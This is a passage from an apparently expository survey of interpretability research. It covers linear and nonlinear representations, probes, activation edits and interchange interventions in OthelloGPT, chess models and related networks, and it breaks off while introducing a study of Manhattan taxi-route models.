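The circle shows that a linear probe can read a feature even when no single vector changes it consistently. The seven days are the corners of a heptagon, and a straight line can separate any one corner from the rest, so a linear probe can identify each day perfectly. But no fixed vector moves every day to the next, because the step from Monday to Tuesday points in a different direction from the step from Thursday to Friday. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) makes the general point that classes can be linearly separable without a consistent direction for changing one into another.

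Engels and colleagues then gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B got 31 of 49 weekday problems and 125 of 144 month problems right, and Llama 3 8B got 29 and 143. In the early layers of these two models, the researchers replaced the point on the circle for the prompt's day or month with the point for another one, and set the rest of that word's vector to its average. This changed the answers almost as much as replacing the whole vector. GPT-2 has circles too, but it got only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems right, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

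*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B represents the months in a circle when it reads them, but works out "six months after August" by ordinary base-10 addition rather than by moving around the circle. It uses the same neurons for this as for numbers, weekdays and hours. Researchers could not have learned this from the shape of the representation or from a successful intervention on it.

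Engels and colleagues note that their circles are still linear in a looser sense, because each lies in a plane and both coordinates can be read with weighted sums. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024) report a more radical exception in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*. They trained recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep everything in a single vector, to memorise a list of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 numbers in that vector, distinguished the positions in the list by magnitude instead of direction.

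A rough analogy is to store two digits as one number, with 3 and 7 becoming 37. The first digit has a large effect on the number and the second a small one. No weighted sum of 37 gives the 7, but subtracting the 30 leaves it. Csordás and colleagues compare the code to the layers of an onion, because any direction cuts through several layers at once. Networks with 128 or more numbers learned a separate linear code for each position, though the researchers found these codes were also compatible with onion-like mechanisms.

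Lee, Canby and colleagues call the claim that networks represent every feature linearly the strong hypothesis. Onion representations refute it, and so do circular ones if "linearly" means along a single direction. The weak hypothesis, that networks represent some features linearly, is consistent with both, but hardly anything could refute it, because someone can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they had in mind.

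### Structure among the Othello directions

Even where directions work well, a list of them can leave out how they are related. Linear probes for Othello find 192 directions, one for each of the three states of each of the 64 squares. Nothing in the list connects "C4 is mine" with "C5 is mine" or with "C4 is empty". Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, trained a probe that has to build all 192 from shared parts. It learns one short vector *r* for each square and another, *f*, for each state. It also converts the network's activations into a table of numbers B that links the two:

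score(square, state) = *r*(square) · B*f*(state)

This probe used 52 numbers for each square and two for each state. It matched the linear probes' accuracy of about 99% with 57.5% as many parameters. Compressing the linear probes to the same size with a general-purpose method reduced their accuracy to 85%. This probe's accuracy at that size therefore depends on separating squares from states.

The squares' vectors also reflect the layout of the board. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among these vectors were its neighbours on the board. The distance between squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their vectors were. It explained only 24% when a random code for the same boards replaced the network's activations, so neither the probe's design nor the typical positions in Othello can fully account for the pattern. This is better evidence of a learned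 layout than the grid-like picture from the original study, which an untrained network partly reproduced.

Using the new probe to edit the network's representation of the board also changed the predicted moves correctly, with almost no errors. Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg show that the network's directions can be broken down into separate vectors for squares and states, but they do not claim that the network itself keeps these vectors separate. Their result is again about what can be read from the representation and changed in it.

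### Linear statistics and nonlinear models

A linear representation does not show that a network has learned more than surface statistics, because static word embeddings, which record only which words occur near each other, also have linear patterns. These patterns are less regular than the famous examples suggest. Lee, Canby and colleagues note that the GloVe embeddings scored 75% on one test of analogies such as "man is to woman as king is to queen" but less than 30% on a larger one.

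Language models may get some of their linearity from how often words occur together in the training text. Merullo and colleagues (2025) tested whether a linear formula could turn a model's vector for one thing into its vector for a related thing. This worked for pairs that often appear together in the training text, such as countries and their capitals, and failed for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. Earlier work found the same contrast even though the model had learned both relations well. In these cases, linearity reflects how often words occur together more than what the model knows. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) also argues that softmax and the standard way of training for next-word prediction encourage linear structure by themselves.

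A network can also have a model without a linear code. The small recurrent networks stored the whole list and used it to produce the right output, which is what matters for representing a state, even though no direction picks out a single item. However, a nonlinear code needs a more flexible probe, which makes it harder to show that the network, rather than the probe, computed the result. A probe that can multiply *m* by *t* will get the colour of every disc right even if the network never computes it.

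## Does the network use what a probe finds?

Even a probe that beats a demanding baseline shows only that the activations contain a property in an accessible form. The rest of the network may ignore it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, describe a tiny network that makes this easy to see. It copies its input *x* into units 1 and 3, leaves unit 2 at zero, and computes its output from the three units:

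output = 0 × unit 1 + 2 × unit 2 + 1 × unit 3 = *x*

A probe can recover the input perfectly from unit 1, but that unit's outgoing weight is zero, so the output depends only on unit 3. The two units have the same value for every input, so probing both can't show which one the network uses.

Large networks can hold a lot of information that they never use. Each MLP in the smallest version of GPT-2 computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding the result to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on later computation, but a probe on the 3,072 numbers can use all of them.

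One way to test whether a network uses a property is to erase it. In amnesic probing, which Elazar and colleagues introduced in 2021, researchers remove the information a probe finds and measure how the network's behaviour changes. In the tiny network, setting unit 1 to zero leaves the output at *x*, but setting unit 3 to zero makes the output zero.

Erasing a property can show that the network depends on something in the erased activations, but damaging any heavily used part of a network is likely to change its output. Changing the property's value is more informative because the researcher can predict what the new output should be.

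### Flipping one disc

Li and colleagues carried out such a test by editing their Othello network's activations until a nonlinear probe classified one disc as the other colour. They calculated a small change to the activations that would bring the probe's output closer to the target board, made that change, and repeated. Probes are trained in the same way, except that here the probe stayed fixed and the activations changed. They then did the same after each later layer.

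In one example, researchers flipped the disc on C4 in the network's representation of the board at layer 5, and the next layer flipped it back. After they repeated the edit at later layers, the network stopped reversing it.

The error score for an edit is the number of illegal moves among the network's most probable moves plus the number of legal moves missing from them. For example, after Black opens on C4 in Othello, Black has discs on C4, D4, E4 and D5, White has one on E5, and White can play C3, C5 or E3. If an edit turns D4 white, C3 becomes illegal, C5 and E3 stay legal, and B4, D6 and F4 become legal. The edited board allows five moves, so the test uses the network's five most probable moves. If these include C3 instead of D6, the error is 2, because one listed move is illegal and one legal move is missing.

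Every illegal move on the list takes the place of a legal one, so it counts as two errors. An average of 0.12 errors per test therefore means about one illegal move in every 17 tests.

Nanda and colleagues replaced the repeated adjustments with a single addition at each layer:

*x*′ = *x* + α*p*

Here *p* is the direction a linear probe found for "mine", "yours" or "empty" on the chosen square, and α sets the strength of the push. The table compares the networks' errors with and without the edit, scored on the altered board in both cases.

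| Edit | Error without edit | Error with edit |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, boards that a legal game can reach | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues, boards that no legal game can reach | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Nanda and colleagues, erasing a disc | 2.73 | 0.02 |
| Nanda and colleagues, flipping a disc in the second half of a game | 1.99 | 0.11 |

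Subtracting the "just flipped" direction for a disc that the latest move had turned over reduced the error from 1.69 to 0.49. The network therefore uses that information too, though this edit was less precise.

The unreachable boards are the harder test. The altered board in the example above is unreachable because Black's first move always leaves four black discs and one white one, and the edit leaves three black and two white. If a board can occur in a real game, an edit might push the activations towards those of a familiar game, and the network could then find the right moves using patterns it learned from such games. No game leads to an unreachable board, so the network can get the moves right only if its later layers work them out from the edited squares, by something like the rules of the game.

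Li's team also used edits to find which squares affect a given prediction. They changed the network's representation of each square in turn and recorded how much the probability of the predicted move fell. In the network trained on random games, the squares with the largest effect were those that made the move legal. In the network trained on expert games, many other squares also mattered, which makes sense because experts choose their moves with the whole board in mind.

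### One edit in the middle layers

Li and colleagues thought that editing only one layer was unlikely to work, but later research showed that it can. Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, made the smallest change at one layer that would make a linear probe's output match the target board. They then scored the network's predictions on the squares where the edit changed whether a move was legal, from −1 for matching the original board to +1 for matching the target board. The score was −0.93 without the edit and +0.82 with it.

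The edit worked best after layers 4 and 5 and failed from layer 6 onwards. According to Brodjian and colleagues, the earlier layers are still gathering information from previous moves, and the later ones compute the legal moves without referring back to those previous moves. An edit made too early is overwritten, and one made too late has no effect on moves the network has already computed. Chawla and colleagues saw a similar limit when they rotated activations to switch their network from ordinary Othello to the version with scrambled square names. At the last layer, the rotation worked for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on.

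Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, replaced the whole vector at one layer with one calculated from the board of a different game. The new vector contained only that board, so the edit could have destroyed other information the network needed. The network still gave clearly higher probabilities to moves that were legal on the new board. In about 28,000 such tests, the edits again worked best at layers 4 and 5. The probes were most accurate at layer 6, so the layer where probes read the board best is not necessarily the best one to edit.

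Edits can also change more than intended. When Baldwin flipped A1, the network's representation of B2 flipped as well. The network then gave a low probability to B4, which was a legal move on the intended board but not on the board the network now represented. The network may store the two squares in overlapping directions, or the probe may have learned that their colours tend to go together.

### Easy to read, hard to change

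Brodjian and colleagues also trained networks on simpler versions of Othello. In one, players can place a disc next to any disc of their own colour. In another, trapped discs never flip, and a third combines both changes. The table gives the accuracy of linear probes on a scale where 0 is no better than guessing each square's most common state and 1 is perfect. The last two columns give edit scores from −1 to +1. The first of these is for edits along the probe's directions, and the second is for edits that replace the activations with ones that a small trained network calculates from the altered board.

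| Game | Probe on the list of moves | Probe on the network | Edit with the probe | Overwriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Othello | 0.792 | 0.975 | +0.82 | +0.81 |
| Adjacent placement | 0.888 | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Adjacent placement, no flips | 0.988 | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| No flips | 1.000 | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |

Probes read the board most easily in the game where edits fail completely. In that game, players place discs as usual but never flip them. A given square therefore always receives the same colour, so the network never needs to represent colour separately from occupancy. Its training data also never shows which moves would be legal if a disc had the other colour.

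However, a failed edit doesn't prove that a network ignores a property. With adjacent placement and no flips, the legal moves depend on the colours, yet both kinds of edit failed at first. Overwriting succeeded, with a score of +0.86, when the researchers calculated the new activations from examples at a single point in the game. The colours did affect the predictions, but the original edits had used one method for every stage of the game.

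A successful edit can mislead in the opposite way. Brodjian and colleagues trained another network to predict what an observer would see as two discs moved around a flat world. Probes could read the discs' positions from the network's activations. Edits along the probes' directions failed, but overwriting the activations worked. The overwritten activations seem to have been a partly finished picture of the next view rather than a representation of where the discs were. The network could therefore be controlled through the discs' positions without storing them as positions.

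Baldwin found a property that could be only partly edited. In a new set of Othello games, each simulated player favoured one corner of the board. A probe identified the corner with 99% accuracy, compared with 93% on a network trained on ordinary random games. Pushing the activations towards a different corner made moves near it more likely, but never fully removed the preference for the old corner. Stronger pushes made the network give legal and illegal moves similar probabilities. The edit also changed the network's representation of the board, so the probe's direction probably combined the player's preference with the board positions that preference tends to produce.

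### Swapping a value between two runs

For most tasks, nobody knows in advance which directions to edit. Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a more general test, the interchange intervention, which takes the new value from another run of the same network. A standard example uses sentences like this one:

"After Mary and John arrived at the shop, John handed a carton of milk to"

The answer is "Mary". A simple algorithm could find it by working out whether the unrepeated name came first or second, and then giving the name in that position. To test whether GPT-2 does this, researchers run it on a second sentence that differs only in beginning "After John and Mary". They save the activations that they think store the answer's position, which is now "second". They then rerun the original sentence with those activations swapped in. If the network uses this algorithm, it should now give the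 second name in the original sentence, "John", even though this is the wrong answer to both sentences.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of such swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. If the answers match for every possible intervention on the algorithm, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network, meaning that it describes what the network does at a higher level. For example, "compute the board, then list the legal moves" might describe the Othello network in this way. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) gives the formal definition, which requires a map from the network's activations to the algorithm's variables.

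The relevant activations may not be individual neurons, so Geiger's group also developed distributed alignment search, which trains one or more directions to make the swaps produce the predicted answers. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) used it on GPT-2 and found a single direction in the residual stream at layer 8 that gave 70% accuracy.

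### Waking a dormant pathway

A swap can also produce the right answer through a part of the network that is normally inactive. In the tiny network from the start of this section, unit 1 follows the input but affects nothing, while unit 2 could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose we run the network on 1 and replace the sum of units 1 and 2 with their sum from a run on 5, leaving the difference between them unchanged.

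| | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Input 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Input 1 after the swap | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The output changes to 5, as it would if we had swapped the network's stored copy of the input. But unit 3, which normally carries the signal, is still 1. The swap used the difference in unit 1 to activate unit 2, which is never active on ordinary inputs.

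Makelov and colleagues argue that the same thing happens in GPT-2. They trained one direction in the MLP at layer 8 and another in the residual stream to change the answer in sentences like the one about Mary and John. They then removed the part of each direction that later weights map to zero. If a direction represents what the network normally uses, removing that part should make little difference. In the table, "gap closed" is the average fall in the right name's scoring lead over the wrong name. Above 100%, the wrong name scores higher on average.

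| What they swapped | Gap closed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the ignored part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The direction in the MLP loses most of its effect, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of it. Swapping one direction in the MLP also has a far larger effect than swapping the whole MLP, which is suspicious.

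Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations naturally vary in directions that later weights ignore, so a good direction can fail the test. For example, when they remove the ignored part of unit 3's direction in the tiny network, swapping in the value from input 5 changes the output from 1 to only 1.8. This figure depends on leaving the remaining direction at its reduced length. If we restore it to length one, the output reaches 5, but it also reaches 5 with the direction through units 1 and 2. Either way, the test cannot identify the dormant pathway in this network.

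Wu and colleagues' criticism of the GPT-2 result is stronger. They regard a method that changes 4.2% of answers as having found nothing, and note that the gap between two scores can shrink by half without changing any answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a partial effect still matters, because three components that each close half the gap would together change the answer. In another experiment on factual recall, Makelov's group trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction probably wouldn't work for other facts.

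Both groups found a direction in the residual stream that works well, so the dispute does not undermine interchange interventions in general. Makelov and colleagues do establish that a successful swap shows what a direction can do to the output. Showing that it does the same on ordinary inputs requires separate evidence, such as a check that the part of the direction that later layers read also varies when nobody intervenes.

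### Matching any algorithm to any network

The map from activations to an algorithm's variables can also be too flexible. Distributed alignment search allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linearity. Sutter and colleagues proved that if any reversible map is allowed, essentially any algorithm for a task can be matched perfectly to any network that performs the task. Their main assumptions are that each layer retains all the information about the input and that suitable activations at each layer can produce any output. A sufficiently complex map can then recover the input, run the algorithm itself, and set the activations to values that produce the required answer.

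Experiments confirmed that this can happen in practice. Nonlinear maps matched the two-step algorithm for sentences like the one about Mary and John to language models with random weights, with interchange accuracy close to 100%. They also matched it to small trained models that cannot do the task. The accuracy of linear maps rose roughly in step with the language model's own ability during training, and approached 100% only at the end.

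Like a probe, a nonlinear map may perform the computation that we attribute to the network. Some nonlinear results may still be informative, because the theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that it will work on new examples. When Sutter and colleagues tested their maps on names that were not in the maps' training data, accuracy was low.

The Othello edits are less vulnerable to both objections. Researchers trained the probes to match the board, not to produce particular moves, so nothing in the training favored a dormant pathway that would change the moves. The linear edits also use one fixed direction for each state of each square, so the edit itself can compute little of the answer. Researchers chose the layer and strength that gave the best results, but Brodjian and colleagues reached the same conclusions when they chose these settings on a separate set of positions.

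### Controls for a successful edit

A successful edit shows that later layers respond to the edited activations as if they represented the probed property, at least in the cases tested. The Othello results are convincing because each edit had to produce a particular set of moves, even on boards that no legal game can reach. They do not rule out that the network also has other ways of choosing its moves.

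A simple control for an edit based on a probe is to make an equally large change in a random direction. Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, did this with a chess network. They used a linear probe's direction to erase the piece on the square that the network was most likely to name next. The network's top choice stayed the same after only 0.05% of these edits, compared with 98.75% of the random changes.

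A change in the top choice could still mean that the edit merely disrupted the network, so Davis and colleagues also measured how much probability the network gave to moves that would be legal without the erased piece. The figure was 41% with no edit, since many moves don't involve that piece, and 89% with the probe's edit. Edits based on sparse autoencoders barely raised it above 41%, a result that might have looked like partial success without the unedited baseline.

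Even after the probe's edits, the network put 11% of its probability on moves that were illegal on the altered board, compared with 0.3% on illegal moves for the original board without edits. Weak edits had little effect, and very strong ones made the network output nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the right strength falls exponentially as the game gets longer, so an edit that works early in a game may be far too strong later.

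## Does the Othello network follow the rules or a collection of shortcuts?

Editing the board in the Othello network's middle layers changes its moves as the rules require, so the network must compute something like the board and use it to choose moves. Probes and edits don't show how it does either. It might apply a compact procedure that finds the lines a new disc completes, flips the discs in between, and checks every empty square. Or it might combine many heuristics, rules of thumb that each cover a few squares and are usually right. Both methods could produce the same board in almost every game.

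### Which squares are full

The easiest part of the board state to compute is which squares are full, because a full square never becomes empty again. The working notes *How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank* trace this computation through the first layer. For every playable square, the first MLP has one neuron that fires only when someone has just played there. This neuron pushes the residual stream away from the probe's direction for "empty". Attention heads carry the same information to later moves. One head copies the move from one turn ago, another copies the one from two turns ago, and others seem to cover older moves, though the notes do not trace those in detail.

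### Carrying the colours forward

The network works out the colours of the discs using attention heads that follow one player's moves. Hazineh and colleagues sorted the heads in their own eight-layer network by what each one attends to. In the third and fourth layers, almost all heads follow either the player about to move or the opponent. Only about a fifth do so in the seventh layer, which suggests that the network has largely worked out the board by then.

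The split between players makes sense because the network labels discs "mine" and "yours". The same player was about to move two turns ago, so the network can copy those labels unchanged, but it has to swap labels from one turn ago.

He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, found an example of this in a smaller Othello network with six layers and 1.2 million weights. They used sparse autoencoders to split each component's output into features, then calculated which earlier features contributed to a later one. In one game, White had just played the eighth move and flipped a black disc. In the third layer, one head copied the state of a white disc from White's previous move, and another copied the states of three black discs from Black's last move with the labels swapped. The flipped disc's state came from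 the current move, where the second layer had already detected the flip.

That detection worked like an AND gate, which responds only when all its inputs are present. The discs from the last three moves lay next to each other on a line, in the order white, black, white. First-layer attention gathered the three moves and who had made them, and the second layer's MLP combined them to mark the middle disc as flipped. At that depth the network has little information about a disc's colour beyond who placed it, so the method is reliable only if none of the three discs has already changed colour.

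He et al. suspect that some illegal moves occur because attention brings in a disc's old colour from an earlier move. Later layers usually cancel this outdated information but may sometimes fail to. The researchers did not test this explanation.

The network seems to detect flips gradually. Nanda and colleagues found that the F1 score of their probe for just-flipped discs rose from 75% after the first layer to 97% after the sixth, without a sudden jump at any layer.

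### A neuron that is usually right

Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argue in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* that the network computes the board by adding up many independent rules, each limited to a small part of it. Their main example is neuron 421 in the second layer of the original eight-layer network. Suppose a player has just put a disc on A4, at the edge of the board, and B4 and C4 are already occupied. Every move must trap at least one opposing disc, and the line from A4 through B4 and C4 is one of only five along which this move could have done so. If it did, B4 and C4 now belong to the player who has just moved. The neuron pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", which amounts to guessing that the move trapped discs along this line.

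The companion note *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours* checks the neuron in 50 games. The neuron fired in the 44 games where B4 and C4 were both occupied when someone played A4. In 37 of these, both squares did belong to the player who had just moved. In the other seven, at least one belonged to the opponent, so the neuron shifted the network's representation of the board towards the wrong answer. Later layers corrected the mistake every time. In one game, for example, the represented colour of C4 was wrong after the third layer, unclear after the fourth, and right after the fifth.

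A second neuron, in the first layer, blocks neuron 421 when B4 is empty. Three attention heads switch this blocking neuron off if B4 appears earlier in the list of moves. This mechanism is specific to particular squares and does not apply to the same shape elsewhere on the board.

One neuron is a small part of the computation. In the case that the note examines most closely, a move just played at A4 accounted, through neuron 421, for only 20–25% of the change in the network's representation of C4 between two layers. The broader claim rests partly on other squares, where Lin and colleagues applied a probe after every layer and found that the network's estimates rose and fell repeatedly before settling, as one would expect from many fallible rules that partly cancel each other out. They say they cannot rule out that the network also contains a compact algorithm.

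Maar (2025) had less success with this step in a bachelor's thesis, *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*. The thesis describes roughly how attention copies colours from earlier moves. Maar also proposed a theory of how the MLPs compute flips, but then disproved it. Maar thinks the work may be mild evidence against Lin and colleagues' account of individual neurons.

### From the board to the legal moves

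The step from the board to the legal moves is better understood. An Othello board has 1,036 patterns of discs in a line that make a move legal, with 15 to 18 for most squares. Lin and colleagues found 610 neurons that each detect one or more of the patterns for a single move, with F1 scores above 99% on 60,000 positions. Such neurons in the fifth to seventh layers covered 75.2% of all patterns. Including other neurons and accepting F1 scores above 90% raised the coverage to 90.6%.

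They then switched these neurons off in positions that contained the neurons' patterns. In the fourth to seventh layers, this lowered the probability of the matching move by an average of 1.5% and raised the probability of other squares by 0.03%. The effect is in the expected direction but small. In the last layer, switching such neurons off raised the probability of the matching move by 15%, so those neurons normally lower the probability of legal moves. Lin and colleagues suspect that this helps even out the probabilities, because every legal move is equally likely in random games.

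A move in Othello is legal exactly when at least one of the patterns for that move is present, so a complete set of accurate pattern detectors would be the rule written out case by case. "Heuristic" is therefore a misleading word for the pattern neurons, even though neuron 421 is sometimes wrong. Other neurons are heuristics in the ordinary sense. Some fire at a certain stage of the game regardless of the moves played, perhaps because corners and edges are more often legal late in the game.

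*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search for such neurons. The researchers fitted a decision tree to each neuron, a flowchart of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move, to predict how strongly the neuron fires. In the sixth layer, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or about 45%. The others may follow longer rules, respond to continuous quantities, or work only in groups.

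When Singh and colleagues replaced the well-explained neurons with their decision trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average values, its performance fell sharply, especially in the sixth and seventh layers. The replacement test is somewhat easy to pass, because the trees received the true board and could supply information that the network had not yet computed. However, the trees predicted the neurons about equally well when they were fitted to the board as probes read it from the network.

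Singh and colleagues ran a more specific test of whether a neuron matters only for its own pattern. For each playable square, they chose two short lines, one diagonal and one straight, that could each make a move there legal. They set the neurons for one line to zero and compared positions that contained only that line with positions that contained only the other. The last two columns leave out the 12 playable squares nearest the centre.

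| Effect on the move's probability | Neurons' own line | Other line | Own line, outer squares | Other line, outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall, in percentage points | 5.7 | 3.1 | 6.2 | 3.1 |
| Falls below a tenth of its old value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Falls below a hundredth of its old value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for their own line. But in most positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability without them, so the network must have other ways to recognise that the move is legal.

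### Legal moves before the board

If the network always computed the board first, the full board should be readable at an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues tested this by finding the first layer at which a probe read all 64 squares correctly. They then found the first layer that gave the correct legal moves by applying the network's final step, which turns a vector into scores for moves, to the residual stream after every layer. From about move 30, the legal moves were sometimes correct at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game.

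The network does not need every square to predict a move, so the test might have been too strict. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried requiring only 90% of the squares, or only those that make the legal moves legal, and saw the same trend. Late in the game, few squares are empty and most of those are legal moves, so a simpler rule might be enough to predict them, such as combining whether a square is empty with whether the player's own discs surround it. The probes also become less accurate near the end, either because the network doesn't need a perfect board by then or because one is hard for it to compute.

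Hazineh and colleagues suggested that their network might rely only on "surface statistics" in late games, because their edits to its board worked best early in the game. That is too strong a claim for the original network, where edits in the second half of the game worked almost as well as edits overall. Hazineh and colleagues edited one layer at a time, while Nanda and colleagues edited every layer, which may explain some of the difference. Nanda and colleagues consider whether the network makes a quick prediction in its early layers and refines it later using the board, or runs two methods side by side.

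### After an illegal move

Another way to study the rules is to give the network an illegal move and see whether its activations register the violation. Cao and colleagues distinguished three kinds:

- **Occupied square:** a player places a disc on a full square.
- **No trap:** a player places a disc on an empty square where it traps nothing.
- **Wrong turn:** the move would be legal, but only for the other player.

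They took positions from random games and compared the move played with illegal moves in the same position, so each pair of move sequences differed only in the last move. A linear probe on the sixth layer told legal moves from illegal ones with 89% accuracy. Its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen illegal move above a randomly chosen legal one, was 0.94, where guessing would give 0.5. A second probe, which sorted moves into legal ones and the three kinds of violation, was right 78% of the time.

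Moves onto occupied squares were the hardest kind of violation to identify, which is surprising because the network tracks occupied squares almost perfectly. In most of these cases the same move appears earlier in the game's move list, so a very simple program could spot the violation. One possible reason is that the network trained only on legal games, so nothing rewarded it for representing that a rule had been broken. The probes may therefore be picking up side effects of an unfamiliar input.

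Cao and colleagues also tried to detect violations without labelled examples. They measured how far the activations *z* moved from one turn to the next and compared this distance with its average μ and typical spread σ at the same point in legal games:

*d*ₜ = ‖*z*ₜ − *z*ₜ₋₁‖,  *g*ₜ = −(*d*ₜ − μₜ)/σₜ

A high *g* means an unusually short step. The detector averages *g* over the suspect move and the three moves after it, then subtracts the average over the four moves before it. It therefore cannot flag an illegal move until three more moves have been played.

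This detector performed modestly, with an AUROC of about 0.68. It reached 0.76 for moves that trap nothing but only 0.60 for moves onto occupied squares. At the best threshold, it caught 66% of illegal moves and wrongly flagged 32% of legal ones. Using the steps between sparse autoencoder features instead raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight designs. As with the probes, these results are only correlations. The network usually avoids illegal moves. When Cao and colleagues had it generate 1,000 games by sampling moves from its own probabilities, 885 contained no illegal move.

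### Can rules of thumb add up to a world model?

The findings in "OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics" don't support the conclusion that the network lacks a world model, though the title suggests it. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg define a world model as an internal state that matches the board in a simple way. This definition doesn't restrict how the network arrives at that state, so thousands of local rules that together produce the right board would satisfy it as well as a compact algorithm would.

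Heuristics would count against a world model if they led directly from the list of moves to the next move. The late-game results suggest that some do, but most of the other evidence suggests that the heuristics work through a shared representation of the board. Nanda, in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, expects a world model to have this form, with many early circuits that jointly compute one model and many later circuits that each use it. To check whether the network keeps more than one copy of the board, Singh and colleagues removed the directions that their linear probe used after the sixth layer and trained a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4% with the original probe to 33% with the new one, no better than guessing among three options, so no second linear copy existed at that layer. Chawla and colleagues found that networks trained on two sets of rules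 largely share one representation of the board.

The local rules do count against the stronger claim that the network has learned flipping as one general rule. Neuron 421 does not respond when the same shape appears one line over. In Beckmann and Queloz's terms, the network would have state-of-the-world understanding but lack principled understanding, at least of how discs flip.

Commenters on Lin and colleagues' post questioned whether a transformer of this size could do much better. At any layer, the network can use only what earlier layers have computed about previous moves. The network mostly finishes computing the board around the sixth layer, so the finished boards of previous moves become available only in the seventh, when it is already computing the legal moves. It therefore can't calculate the flips from the last finished board and has to use partly finished boards, which are bound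 to contain guesses.

Another commenter pointed out that even an ordinary program for checking legal moves performs a long series of local checks when it runs on a processor. If those checks ran in parallel, they would look like many unrelated rules. The commenter suggested asking whether a short description could generate all the rules. One sentence about lines of discs generates all 1,036 legal-move patterns. Nobody knows whether a short description could also generate the rules that compute the board, because researchers have traced only a few of them.

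### What happens in unusual positions

The accounts make different predictions about unusual positions. A network with a compact procedure should make no more mistakes in rare positions than in common ones. One that had memorised whole boards should fail on any new board. A network with local rules should handle an unusual board made up of familiar lines, but make mistakes when a rare arrangement triggers a faulty rule and nothing corrects the error.

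The network's correct predictions on edited boards that no legal game can reach could come from either a compact procedure or local rules. Pattern neurons would still work on such boards, because each one responds to a single line, whether or not the rest of the board could occur in a legal game.

Local rules can cover only what the training games contain. Vafa and colleagues found that the network trained on random Othello games handles forced, unusual moves almost perfectly, while the one trained on championship games fails at once. In *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024) also gave sequences of random legal moves to a network trained on real games. They used its attention to infer a causal structure for each sequence. The network tended to predict legal moves when this structure was clear, and when it predicted illegal ones, its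 attention had also failed to capture such a structure.

Chess networks trained on human games have a similar weakness. One network that Balogh and Jelasity trained on 16 million human games seemed fairly robust when games began with openings from its training data. Their program, which looks for moves likely to provoke an illegal reply, succeeded in fewer than 40% of those games. When the games began with random legal moves instead, it succeeded more often:

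| Random moves at the start | Program succeeds | Random legal moves succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 66.7% | 24.4% |
| 40 | 78.5% | 36.0% |
| 60 | 86.4% | 49.5% |

Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the network has not captured the abstract rules of chess. Their result is hard to reconcile with a compact procedure, but it could come from faulty rules for either computing the board or choosing moves from it. Lin and colleagues proposed a more direct test for Othello, collecting the network's rare illegal moves and checking whether they occur in unusual cases that its local rules handle badly.

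## Do errors on unusual routes show that a network has no map?

When a network makes an illegal move in an unusual position, its representation of the position may be wrong, or it may be failing to use a correct representation. Researchers have disagreed about this most directly in the case of a network trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. In 2024, one team concluded from the network's errors that it was "very far from recovering the true street map". Two years later, another team looked inside the same network and found an almost complete map.

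### Learning Manhattan from lists of turns

Vafa and colleagues built their routes on a street map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 connections between them. Each route in the training data consists of a symbol for the starting point, a symbol for the destination, a list of turns in eight compass directions (such as N or SW) and a symbol for the end. Nothing in the data indicates where any intersection is. The team trained networks on three kinds of route:

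- **Shortest paths:** 2.9 million routes, each the shortest way between the start and end of a real taxi ride from 2014.
- **Noisy shortest paths:** 31 million routes, each the shortest way after the researchers had added random traffic delays to the streets.
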